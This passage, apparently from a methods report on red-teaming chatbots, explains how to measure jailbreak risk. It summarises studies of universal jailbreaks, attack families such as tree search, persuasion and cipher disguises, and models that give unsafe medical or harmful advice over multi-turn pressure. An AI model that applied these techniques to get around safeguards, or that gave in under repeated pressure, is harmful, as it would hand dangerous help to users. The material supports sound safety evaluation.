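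Average skill is also a poor summary of a team because teams with the same average can have very different chances of finding a fault. If ten testers work independently and each has a 10 percent chance of finding a fault in an unsafe system, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent. If instead one tester has a 91 percent chance and the other nine have a 1 percent chance each, the average is still 10 percent, but the team's chance is 92 percent. For a given average, a team is most likely to miss the fault when all its members are equally skilled.

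If the second team hires 90 more people who never succeed, its average falls to 1 percent while its chance of finding the fault stays at 92 percent. If its one strong tester leaves, that chance falls to 9 percent. A report that gave only the number of testers and their average success rate would obscure both changes.

Average success rates can also mislead when people choose what to attack. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, 28.8 percent of submissions against one model succeeded without a particular defence, and 43.7 percent succeeded with it. The defence probably did not make the model that much weaker. Participants may have reused attacks they had already perfected, or more skilled people may have tried the defended version.

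### Describing the testers in a report

To interpret a test that found no failures, readers need to know how much testing each person did as well as the total. A report should state how many people were active, how they were recruited and paid, how the attempts and hours were divided among them, and whether they shared findings.

In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 paid remote workers attacked GPT-5-Mini and a version of it trained to resist attacks. They succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks against the original and 11.7 percent against the hardened version. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the drop, because the workers made more attempts per task against the hardened version, averaging 52 compared with 33 against the original.

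The report also needs evidence of attack skill, preferably each tester's record against a positive control. The control should be about as hard to break as the target, because testers who can break only an easy control may have had no chance against the target. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded 0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, while attacks that had broken Opus worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time.

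A report should state separately what the testers know about the subject and what they know about the users. For a medical chatbot, it should give the clinical qualifications of the testers, or of whoever checked the answers, and list the languages in which they tested. The description "fifty experts" is not enough, because it could mean fifty people who are skilled at attacking chatbots but unable to recognise a dangerous prescription.

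For automated testers, the report should give the attacking model, its instructions, the number of attempts per goal and whether anyone adapted the attack to the defence. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that instructions for human testers often specify the expertise they need, while instructions for automated testers do so less often. Some automated testers are instructed to act as an "expert machine learning researcher" with little explanation of what that involves. This label is not evidence of skill, so automated testers should have to break the same positive control as human testers.

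## Tests that vary the kind of attack

Testers learn only about the kinds of attack they try. Suppose a chatbot is vulnerable to just one of 20 families of attack, and attacks from that family work one time in ten. If a team picks one family at random and sends 1,000 variants of it, it has a 95 percent chance of seeing no failures. If it instead divides the 1,000 attempts equally among the 20 families, it has a 99.5 percent chance of seeing at least one.

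If testers try independent variants from one family of attacks, 1,000 refusals exclude a failure rate above 0.3 percent for that family, whereas 50 refusals exclude only rates above 5.8 percent. A developer who has just repaired a weakness would therefore want to test many variants of the attack that exposed it. But a claim about attacks in general needs attempts from many families, and testers then need a way to measure how varied their attempts were.

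### How to measure variety

Attacks differ in technique, subject, and language. They also differ in what the user wants, which might be instructions, encouragement, or a text to send to somebody else. A chatbot that refuses to write malware when asked in English might do it when asked in Swahili.

Testers can lay out these differences as a grid. Ten families of technique, ten subjects, five languages and three user goals make 1,500 cells. A thousand rewordings of one attack all fall in a single cell. Ten attempts in every cell would take 15,000 prompts, which few teams can run, but any team can list the cells it left empty so that readers know where a test that found no failures provides no direct evidence.

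The attempts within a cell may still be near copies of each other. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) warns that an attack method judged only by its success rate may produce one effective attack and no others. It therefore measures how many queries a method needs for each additional unique success, how similar in meaning the successful attacks are, and how many clusters of tactics they form. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) also measures how far each success is from known attacks and how many of six threat categories the successes cover. The category count is weak by itself because one success in each category earns a full score.

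Most of these measures describe successful attacks, so a test that found no failures has no score on them. Testers who find no failures should support that result by measuring how similar all the attacks they tried were to one another.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compare attacks by the techniques they use. If two attacks use four techniques between them and have two in common, their overlap is 0.5. When N working attacks count equally and the average overlap between pairs is r, they amount to N/(1 + (N − 1)r) distinct attacks. This formula has the same form as the one for the effective sample size that Kaur recommends reporting for similar prompts. Ten attacks amount to 1.8 distinct ones if their average overlap is 0.5, and 5.3 if it is 0.1. The measure is imperfect because a single output filter may stop two attacks that have no technique in common.

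### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues tested models from four companies for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, in June and July 2026. They assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three are core strategies that carry the harmful request, for example by placing it in a fictional document. The rest add context, disguise the text or follow up on the model's reply. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, even with restrictions on which ones can go together.

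The team tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, plus 500 that one experienced tester had put together. It spread both sets evenly over the 23 core strategies. The harmful requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 in each. The team counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the requests in a domain.

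To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it unless it worked on at least four. They tried the remaining combinations on another 24 requests, and those that worked on at least half of these went on to the full 72. A combination with a true success rate of 75 percent would fail the first screen only about 3 percent of the time, so the screening reduced accuracy only slightly.

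| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The two lower costs are simple averages of spending per jailbreak found, so a model that yields many near copies of one attack looks cheaper to break. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding one jailbreak in a given domain, correcting for near copies. Their estimates ranged from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini, except in biology, where no combination was universal on either model.

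The $14,200 is a lower limit based on the rule of three. It is rough, because Timm and colleagues give the same figure for an attacker who screens each combination on eight requests and for one who tests each on 103. By their own formula, screening should make the search far cheaper when almost no combinations pass. The limit also assumes that the attacker searches this pool of combinations at random with FAR.AI's tools. Somebody with a new idea might spend much less.

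Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol clearly did better than the other two models, but many attacks could remain undiscovered. None of the thousand random combinations succeeded, which puts an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the share that are universal jailbreaks. If the team had drawn them evenly from 100 million, up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain among these techniques alone. Each core strategy appeared in only about 43 random combinations, so the upper bound for combinations using any one strategy is close to 7 percent.

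A model with no universal jailbreaks may still fail in other ways. An attack that worked on 70 percent of the requests in a domain would not appear in the table. Timm and colleagues write that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail in testing here", but when they repeated each request ten times without a jailbreak, GPT-5.6 Sol answered one of the 36 detailed cyber requests. Their automated judge also missed a third of the biology successes that people recognised, so an attack that worked on nearly every biology request could have scored below the threshold.

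On Grok, 77 percent of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 6.3 percent of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46 and 1.8 percent. But the ten pairs of model and domain ranked in nearly the same order by expert and random success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made attacks on the same weak points more effective and did not find different weak points.

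That conclusion partly follows from the test's design. The expert had to choose from the same 67 techniques and spread them over the same core strategies, so the test was very unlikely to reveal a weakness that needed a new technique. The correlation suggests that low-effort random search can show which domains are weakest, even though it badly understates how easily an expert could make the chatbot fail in them.

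FAR.AI also left out every attack that adapts to the model's replies, because running them on so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress.

### Four families of attack on three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tests Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and includes adaptive attacks. Its author, Nicola Franco, heads the institute's AI Security Lab in Turin and used the lab's open-source testing tool. The institute says it has no affiliation with Anthropic.

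The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from privacy to child safety, and four families of attack. In *tree search*, an attacker model writes several versions of a request and develops the most promising ones. In *iterative refinement*, it rewrites the request after each refusal. In *persuasion*, it rewrites the request once, without feedback, using tactics such as an appeal to authority. *Static disguises* are fixed changes to the request, such as ciphers and role-play templates.

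| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Iterative refinement (incomplete) | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not run |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

A team that used only static disguises could have found 17 failures in nearly 47,000 attempts on Fable 5 and concluded that the model was almost unbreakable. The failure rates for static disguises and tree search aren't quite comparable, because one tree search includes several prompts while each static disguise counts as a separate attempt. Counting all six disguises of a request as one trial would raise the static-disguise rate for Opus 4.8 to 1 percent at most, still far below the 8.5 percent for tree search.

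The institute confirmed the failures in two stages. A fast automated scorer flagged 6,840 replies, then five judge models from five companies, none of them Anthropic, assessed each one. A reply counted only if at least four judges rated it harmful. That left 3,217 confirmed replies: 1,315 from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. These totals cannot be used to rank the models, because Fable 5.1 faced only two of the four attack families. Humans have not checked the confirmed replies at scale, and the judges were never given any harmful replies that the scorer missed.

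On the two families that all three models faced, Fable 5 failed in 2.7 percent of attempts, Opus 4.8 in 5.8 percent and Fable 5.1 in 8.2 percent. The weak points were also different in each model:

- Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests, with a failure rate of 26.7 percent for phishing and ransomware and 21.9 percent for developing exploits. Both Fable models were at or near zero on these.
- Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6 percent of attempts about psychological manipulation and 31.7 percent of those about white-collar crime.
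- Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7 percent, although it was the most resistant overall.

A developer that tested only cyber requests would have found failure rates of 9.2 percent for Opus 4.8, 0.3 percent for Fable 5 and 1.2 percent for Fable 5.1, and would have missed most of the newest model's problems.

Some of Fable 5's advantage came from not replying. It returned text in 56 percent of the tree search and persuasion attempts, compared with 91 percent for Opus 4.8 and 76 percent for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded at similar rates against all three models (10.1 percent for Opus 4.8, 9.7 for Fable 5 and 12.1 for Fable 5.1), but the rates for persuasion still differed widely (3.1, 0.7 and 9.5 percent, in the same order). An empty reply is as safe for the user as a refusal, but Fable 5 might lose much of its advantage if a developer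 made it answer more often.

The institute acknowledges that part of the increase in success from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 may come from a better attacker, because it tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacker model. It argues that a better attacker should have raised success about equally in both families of attack, whereas the jump was much larger for persuasion. But persuasion depends entirely on one well-written prompt, while a search can recover from a bad one, so a better attacker might well help persuasion more. The institute has not run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the question.

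### No failures in one test and many in another

FAR.AI also tested Opus 4.8 and found no universal jailbreaks in any domain, including cyber. Yet the Italian institute's study got harmful answers from the same model to 18.5 percent of the cyber requests on which it tried iterative refinement. Both results can be right because FAR.AI tested whether one fixed attack would work on three quarters of its requests, while the Italian institute let the attacker write a new prompt for every request. An attacker could in principle get harmful answers to every request in a domain this way without having a universal jailbreak. The two groups also used different requests and different judges.

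The two studies' results for Fable 5 differ mostly because of the subjects they tested. FAR.AI tested only weapons and cyber requests, and when it sent these without a jailbreak, Anthropic's system blocked every one before the model could reply. The Italian institute found most of Fable 5's failures in other areas, such as misinformation, where Anthropic may have had less reason to install strict filters. Both studies found Fable 5 hard to break on cyber requests, where they overlap.

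The contrast is sharpest for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card confirms Penligent's account that the British AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal cyber jailbreaks of the model in every round of testing, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, with no apparent loss of the model's ability. As of late November 2026, the red-team posts listed by AISI included no separate report on these jailbreaks, so the public account is OpenAI's summary.

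The British testers had much more help than FAR.AI or an ordinary attacker. OpenAI gave them the exact wording of its policy, the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' results in real time. An attacker who sees only that a request was blocked has to guess which layer blocked it and why, so the testers' hours don't show how long a criminal would need. The targets also differed, because FAR.AI tested the released model after OpenAI had worked to block the specific attacks that the institute reported.

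OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. With safeguards running, the best attack it found let the model solve 10 percent of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of hacking exercises. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model solved none under the same attack. This is good evidence that the stronger safeguards work, but only against that attack.

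Two biology tests of GPT-5.6 Sol also gave different results. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the model refused only 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90 percent. In FAR.AI's test without jailbreaks, the model gave no detailed, usable answer to any of 72 biology requests, even with ten tries at each. FAR.AI used its own set of requests and counted only such answers as failures, whereas SecureBio scored whether the model refused. A reply that neither refuses nor gives usable instructions would count against the model in SecureBio's test but not in FAR.AI's.

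### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

Testers who have found several kinds of failure want to know how likely they are to find another. Ecologists face a similar problem when they sample insects in a forest and estimate how many species they have missed. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme applied ecologists' methods to software testing, treating each kind of program behaviour as a species and each test input as a sample.

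The basic tool is the *Good-Turing estimator*. If f₁ kinds have appeared exactly once in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is about f₁/n.

The result of any one attempt would be new to someone who had seen all the others only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the record. The share of attempts for which this is true is f₁/n, which is a good guide to the chance that one more attempt will produce a new kind of result.

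Suppose testers make 2,000 attempts on a chatbot and 12 kinds of failure appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is 12/2,000, or 0.6 percent. If that estimate is right, the next 100 attempts have a 45 percent chance of revealing at least one new kind. The estimate doesn't depend on the total number of failures. A test of 2,000 attempts that produced 40 failures, 20 of each of two kinds, would give an estimate of zero, because no kind appeared exactly once.

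A formula by the statistician Anne Chao puts the minimum number of undiscovered kinds at about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. With 12 kinds seen once and six seen twice, that minimum is about 12. If exactly 12 kinds were missing and they shared the 0.6 percent equally, each would turn up about once in 2,000 attempts.

These estimates can be quite uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that holds whatever the distribution of kinds. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate from n independent attempts differs from the truth by no more than

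1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n).

For 2,000 attempts and 95 percent confidence, this margin is 11.4 percentage points, so testers who estimate a 0.6 percent chance of a new kind would have to report 12 percent as a firm upper bound. Reducing the margin to 0.6 points would take more than 700,000 attempts. Böhme notes that in practice the estimator seems to do nearly as well as any natural alternative, so the usual error is probably much smaller than the margin.

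*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimator also applies when there have been no failures. Testers then sort all the chatbot's replies into kinds, including harmless ones. A first failure would be a new kind of reply, so the chance of a failure can't exceed the chance of seeing any new kind. This may add little to a chatbot test. If 12 kinds of harmless reply each appeared exactly once in 2,000 attempts with no failures, the estimated limit would be 0.6 percent, while the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15 percent.

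The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. If testers merged the 12 kinds into three broader ones, each with four failures, the estimate would fall from 0.6 percent to zero even though the chatbot had not changed. If they treated every rewording as a new kind, the estimate would rise. They should write down the classification before the test, for the same reason they write down what counts as a failure.

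A *discovery curve* plots the number of kinds found against the number of attempts, and the Good-Turing estimate is its slope at the latest attempt. When the curve flattens, the current method is finding fewer new kinds per attempt. In the Italian institute's study, just over half of the successful tree-search attacks on each Fable model succeeded at the first of three steps, so longer searches of the same sort would probably have added less and less. Even when the curve flattens, the chatbot may still have plenty of faults that another method would find.

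The Good-Turing estimate is valid only if the next attempt comes from the same source as the earlier ones, so it no longer applies when an attacker invents a new technique. Against Opus 4.8, switching from static disguises to tree search raised the attack success rate from 0.17 to 8.5 percent, an increase that no statistical analysis of the static attempts alone could have predicted.

An adaptive tester's habits can also distort the estimate. A tester who finds a new failure will often try variations on it, so a kind of failure seen once becomes one seen several times, and the estimate falls. If the tester instead moves on to a different attack as soon as one works, more kinds are seen only once, and the estimate rises.

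Researchers have started to apply the method to AI, but seldom to attacks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses it to analyse facts that appear only once in a model's training data. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends it to situations that a machine-learning system has encountered too rarely to handle reliably, and includes applications to sensors.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) comes closer to chatbot testing. It develops an estimator that remains valid when testers check the result repeatedly and decide as they go whether to continue. With the ordinary estimator, a team that stops as soon as the estimated risk looks low enough will tend to stop when the estimate is low by chance, and so report too low a risk. The method aims to cover the range of situations that arise in use after release, so it suits failures that ordinary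 users might encounter. An attacker who deliberately looks for situations outside normal use is not sampling from that range.

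## Tests that vary the length of the conversation

Users often continue a conversation for many turns, and a chatbot that refuses a request at first may give in later.

### A constant risk per turn

Suppose a chatbot has a 0.1 percent chance of failing on each turn, regardless of what happened on earlier turns. The probability that it gets through 100 turns without a failure is 0.999^100, or about 90.5 percent, so about 9.5 percent of 100-turn sessions contain at least one failure.

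Upper bounds on the failure rate grow with conversation length in the same way. If testers send 1,000 single prompts and record no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent per turn, or about 26 percent per 100-turn session. Ten 100-turn sessions without a failure, which also total 1,000 turns, give the same bound. To get the per-session bound below 1 percent, testers need 299 such sessions, or about 29,900 turns.

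Single prompts measure only the risk of failure on the first turn, which may differ from the risk on the fiftieth. Testers could use them in place of conversations only if the risk were the same on every turn.

Formal safety guarantees also weaken as conversations get longer. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) points out that multiplying a guaranteed minimum of safety per turn over a conversation gives a total that falls exponentially. A guarantee of 99 percent per turn becomes 90 percent over ten turns and 37 percent over 100. The paper's method aims for a tighter guarantee by grouping similar turns and tracking how the margin of safety changes between them.

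Some failures appear only across several turns. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations in which every exchange scores below a filter's threshold while the session as a whole becomes unsafe. For example, a user could collect a dangerous procedure in harmless-looking pieces. Testers who score each reply separately would record that session as safe however long it was, so they should write down in advance whether the judge assesses replies or whole sessions.

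### Survival curves

Medical statisticians developed survival analysis to study how long patients live after treatment. Testers can use it to study how many turns a conversation lasts before its first failure. The *hazard* at turn t, written h(t), is the chance that a conversation fails at that turn if it hasn't failed before. The share of conversations that get past turn t without a failure is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

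In a hypothetical test of 100 conversations, ten fail at the first turn and 18 of the remaining 90 fail at the second, so the hazards are 10 and 20 percent and S(2) is 72 percent. Twelve users then leave, and six of the 60 remaining conversations fail at the third turn, a hazard of 10 percent, which brings S(3) to 65 percent. The 12 conversations that ended early are *censored*, meaning that they count only for the turns they lasted. This method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, assumes that they would have failed as often as the rest, which is doubtful if people tend to leave when a conversation is going badly.

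Safety training can change when failures happen as well as how often. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026, *SaFeR-Steer*) used conversations of up to ten turns to train two small models that accept both images and text. The training made both models safer and moved their remaining failures to later turns. This is an improvement for users, but it also makes a short test more likely to miss the failures that remain. If a developer retrained a chatbot until all its failures came after the sixth turn, a five-turn test would find none.

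*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises each survival curve by the area under it up to a limit of 20 steps, which gives the average number of steps before the event. This average can't exceed the limit, so a system that always failed at step 21 would get a perfect score.

A falling hazard is also easy to misread as a sign that conversations become safer as they go on. If half of all conversations have a 50 percent risk of failure on every turn and the other half a 1 percent risk, the overall hazard falls from 25.5 percent at the first turn to 4 percent at the fifth. It falls because most of the high-risk conversations have already failed, while the risk in each remaining conversation is unchanged.

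This may explain part of a puzzling result in Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), *Time-To-Inconsistency*. They followed nine models through up to eight attempts to talk them out of a correct answer, a total of 36,951 turns, and found that the risk of failure per turn varied widely. An abrupt change from one user message to the next raised the risk sharply, while a large total change over the conversation seemed to lower it. Li and colleagues suggest that the models adapt. But longer conversations also accumulate more change, which could make change appear to lower the risk in some of their analyses. They also report that the quarter of conversations with the most total change typically failed after about four turns, compared with nearly eight for low-risk ones, which is hard to reconcile with change lowering the risk. The failures were wrong answers to academic questions, so the study is better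 evidence that the risk varies between turns than it is about harmful content.

### Three turns about self-treatment

In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) examined whether chatbots keep refusing when a user keeps asking. They prepared 500 invented scenarios in which a user describes a serious condition, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, says they plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for medication advice. In two follow-up messages, the user seeks the same advice in different words, for instance by asking what doctors usually prescribe. All eight models received the same messages, for a total of 4,000 conversations. A reply counted as unsafe if it gave the user something to act on, even if it also urged them to see a doctor.

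The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4 percent on the first turn to 63.0 percent on the second, then fell to 53.1 percent on the third. At least one reply was unsafe in 71.6 percent of conversations. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a fully safe reply, 61.4 percent later included an unsafe one.

The observed failure rate of 71.6 percent falls between two simple estimates. If the first-turn rate had applied throughout, 60 percent of conversations would have failed. Combining the three actual rates as if the turns were independent gives 87 percent, which is too high because unsafe replies cluster in the same conversations.

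The hazards also differ from the rates per turn. Of the 2,915 conversations that started safely, 1,565 failed at the second turn, a hazard of 53.7 percent. Only 224 of the remaining 1,350 first failed at the third, a hazard of 16.6 percent. Nearly nine in ten of the unsafe replies on the third turn came in conversations that had already failed. Another 495 conversations returned to a safe reply on the third turn after an unsafe one on the second, but the user had already received the unsafe advice.

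| Model | Unsafe first reply | At least one unsafe reply | Safe at first, unsafe later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 35.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 49.0% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 58.8% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 74.2% | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 86.6% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 97.2% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 80.8% | 70.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 90.6% | 79.5% |

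A single-turn test would have ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above GPT-5.4 Mini, although Gemini later gave unsafe advice in nearly every conversation. The wording of the follow-up also mattered. When the first reply was safe, asking what other people take led to an unsafe reply 79.9 percent of the time, compared with 21.5 percent for asking about pharmacies or how to get the medicine.

These percentages don't estimate how often patients get dangerous advice, because every user in the test was seriously ill and had announced a plan to self-treat, and the models ran without the instructions a company would normally add. The rule is also strict. It counts a reply that confirms the usual treatment as unsafe, and some readers will think a chatbot should answer such a question. An earlier round with less uniform settings gave noticeably different figures for several models, especially Grok. However, the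 rise from the first turn to the second appeared in every model.

### Fifty replies under pressure

Most multi-turn tests stop after three to ten turns. Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested much longer conversations in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. The three models they tested have freely downloadable weights and at most 26 billion parameters. A second copy of each model acted as a "shadow user", which kept pursuing a harmful aim whatever the first copy replied. They used two opening requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons, and a safety classifier labelled every reply.

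They count depth in messages from both sides, so a conversation of depth 101 contains 51 replies from the chatbot. For depths up to 11, they let each side write two alternatives at every step and followed every branch. Each tree had 2,048 paths, and they built ten trees for each model and request. Longer conversations have too many branches to follow, so they sampled 2,500 single-path conversations for each model and request, or 15,000 altogether.

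| Model and request | Safe at first reply | At sixth reply (depth 11) | At 51st reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Between two thirds and three quarters of each decline had happened by the sixth reply. At least for these models, a six-reply test would have shown most of the decline at about an eighth of the full length.

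The table gives the share of replies that were safe at each depth, including replies in conversations that had already had a failure. The share of conversations with no failure through the 51st reply can't be higher than the share whose 51st reply was safe, and is probably much lower.

The 100 percent scores also rest on small samples. Each tree contains only two first replies, so ten trees supply 20 per model and request. With no failures in 20, the first-turn failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent. The 15,000 long conversations all start from the same two requests, so they provide a good measure of the decline for those requests but can't establish how common it is for others.

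It is also uncertain how far the results apply to leading commercial chatbots, which probably run on much larger models and have filters around them. Small models may lose track of a long conversation more easily. *TAF-MED* also found a decline in far more capable models, but over three turns, so the size of their decline over 50 replies is unknown. Salmani and Lewis describe their results as a proof of concept.

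### Users who only suggest a wrong answer

A long conversation can lead a chatbot into error even when nobody intends it. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, turned multiple-choice medical questions into a "stick-or-switch" conversation. The model first chooses between the right answer and one wrong one. If it chooses correctly, the user offers another wrong answer and, without arguing or insisting, asks the model to stick or switch. This repeats until the model switches or the options run out.

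Guo and colleagues tested 17 models on three sets of questions. They compared each model's accuracy when it saw all the options at once with how often it kept the right answer to the end of a conversation. On MedQA, which is based on the American medical licensing exam, the average fell from 57.4 to 41.0 percent. They call this loss the "conversation tax". It compounds with each turn because each suggestion is another chance for the model to abandon the right answer.

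However, the 8, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen 3 account for most of that average. They kept the right answer about 6 percent of the time on MedQA and 13 percent on the other two sets. A model choosing at random between two answers would pick the right one four times in a row 6.25 percent of the time and three times in a row 12.5 percent of the time, so these models may have been guessing instead of yielding to the user. Without them, the average loss on MedQA is about 7.5 points instead of 16.4. GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, lost less than one point.

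A second experiment removed the right answer, so the model should have chosen "none of the above" and kept that answer. On MedQA, only 25 percent of these abstentions lasted to the end of the conversation. Guo and colleagues report this as a fall of 32.4 points, but for every model the starting figures in their abstention table are identical to those in their accuracy table. The fall therefore seems to compare accuracy at the start with abstention at the end, and shouldn't be taken as the effect of conversation.

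Models that had abstained were also offered either the right answer or another wrong one. On the hardest set, which consisted of real clinical cases, GPT-4o switched to the right answer 94 percent of the time and to the wrong one 53 percent of the time. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 93 percent and 20 percent. A user with no bad intent could trigger this kind of failure by mentioning a mistaken self-diagnosis, and a test that included only attackers would miss it.

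### Certifying a defined set of conversations

There are far too many possible conversations to test them all, but testers can sample from a set they have defined. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called C3LLM.

1. Take a harmful request from HarmBench. The main tests used 68, of which 28 concerned chemical and biological harm and 40 concerned cybercrime.
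2. Have language models write less harmful questions related to it, and keep 100.
3. Link questions that are similar in meaning but not near copies, to make a map of plausible next questions.
4. Fix a rule for moving around the map, such as choosing questions at random, following the links, or changing course after a refusal. The rule gives every possible conversation a known probability.
5. Draw 50 conversations according to that rule, run them on the target, and have a judge model decide whether each contains a catastrophic reply.
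6. Calculate the 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval for the failure rate.

Each trial is a whole conversation, so calculating the interval requires no assumption about how risk changes from turn to turn. The interval also doesn't depend on how many conversations are possible. This makes the method much sounder than extrapolating from single prompts.

With 50 conversations, the intervals are wide. Even with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 7.1 percent. This was the typical result for Amazon's Nova Premier on cybercrime under two of the four rules. (Amazon helped fund the work.) DeepSeek-R1's typical interval on cybercrime was 72 to 94 percent when the questions came in random order, some with a jailbreak attached.

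Claude Sonnet 4's results depended heavily on the rule. Its typical interval on cybercrime was 3 to 21 percent with that same random order, but 20 to 47 percent when the conversation followed the links and ended near the harmful request. Wang and colleagues give the median limits over all requests in a category, so the limits for individual requests could be considerably higher.

Wang and colleagues also found that their lower limits on the failure rate for conversations often exceeded the failure rate for single questions. For cybercrime, the difference was more than five percentage points in 700 of 960 combinations of model, request and rule. Part of that gap may exist because a conversation gives the model more chances to fail. Five questions with a 10 percent risk each would produce at least one failure 41 percent of the time, even if the conversation had no effect. The lower limit exceeded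 the failure rate for fixed sequences of five questions by more than five points in only 95 of the 960 combinations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither comparison is exact.

The certification is narrower than its name suggests. It covers only conversations drawn by the stated rule from the stated questions, with failures as the judge model defines them. It doesn't cover new questions that users write. It also doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the worst conversation in the set, because the interval describes an average. *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, the researchers' summary for general readers, criticizes prompts written by experts for not capturing the full range of possible outcomes, but a hundred questions written by language models can't capture it either.

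### Separating length from pressure

In most of these experiments, the pressure builds as the conversation gets longer. Salmani and Lewis concede that in theirs, the number of turns, the user's accumulated demands and the chatbot's own earlier replies all grow together. But they also found that the shadow user's messages became less openly harmful as the conversations went on, while the chatbot's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the history matters as well as the latest message, though a message that the classifier labels safe can still pursue a harmful aim indirectly.

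Pressure isn't always necessary. Wang and colleagues observed that models were more likely to answer a harmful question when it came among others, even unrelated ones. Testers could separate the possible causes with a few extra comparisons:

- Make the harmful request once, after 50 turns of ordinary conversation. If it succeeds more often than in a new chat, length alone has an effect.
- Make the request in 50 new chats. This measures how many failures come from repeated attempts alone.
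- Keep the pressure but replace the chatbot's earlier replies with fixed refusals. If failures become rarer, its own concessions were part of the cause. Jamil and Schmitt recommend something similar, with the same safe first reply for every model.

The right fix depends on the cause. Limiting session length would help if long conversations cause the failures, but it would do little against someone who can open a new chat and start again.

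Tests with simulated users can understate or overstate failures. The shadow user was no more capable than its target, and a skilled person might have succeeded sooner. Experienced human testers in 2024 needed more than one turn for most of their successes. But the shadow user also never got bored, accepted a refusal or changed its mind, as real people do. The patients in *TAF-MED* read from a script, so a good first answer couldn't persuade them to see a doctor.

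### Choosing session lengths from real use

For ordinary use, developers can take session lengths from their own records. They shouldn't test only the typical length, because long sessions account for a disproportionate share of failures. Suppose 90 percent of sessions last five turns, 9 percent last 30 and 1 percent last 200, with a constant risk of 0.1 percent per turn. The failure rates are then 0.5, 3.0 and 18.1 percent respectively, and 0.9 percent of all sessions fail. A test of only five-turn sessions would give an estimate of 0.5 percent. The 200-turn sessions account for a fifth of all failed sessions, and their share would be larger if the risk per turn rose with length.

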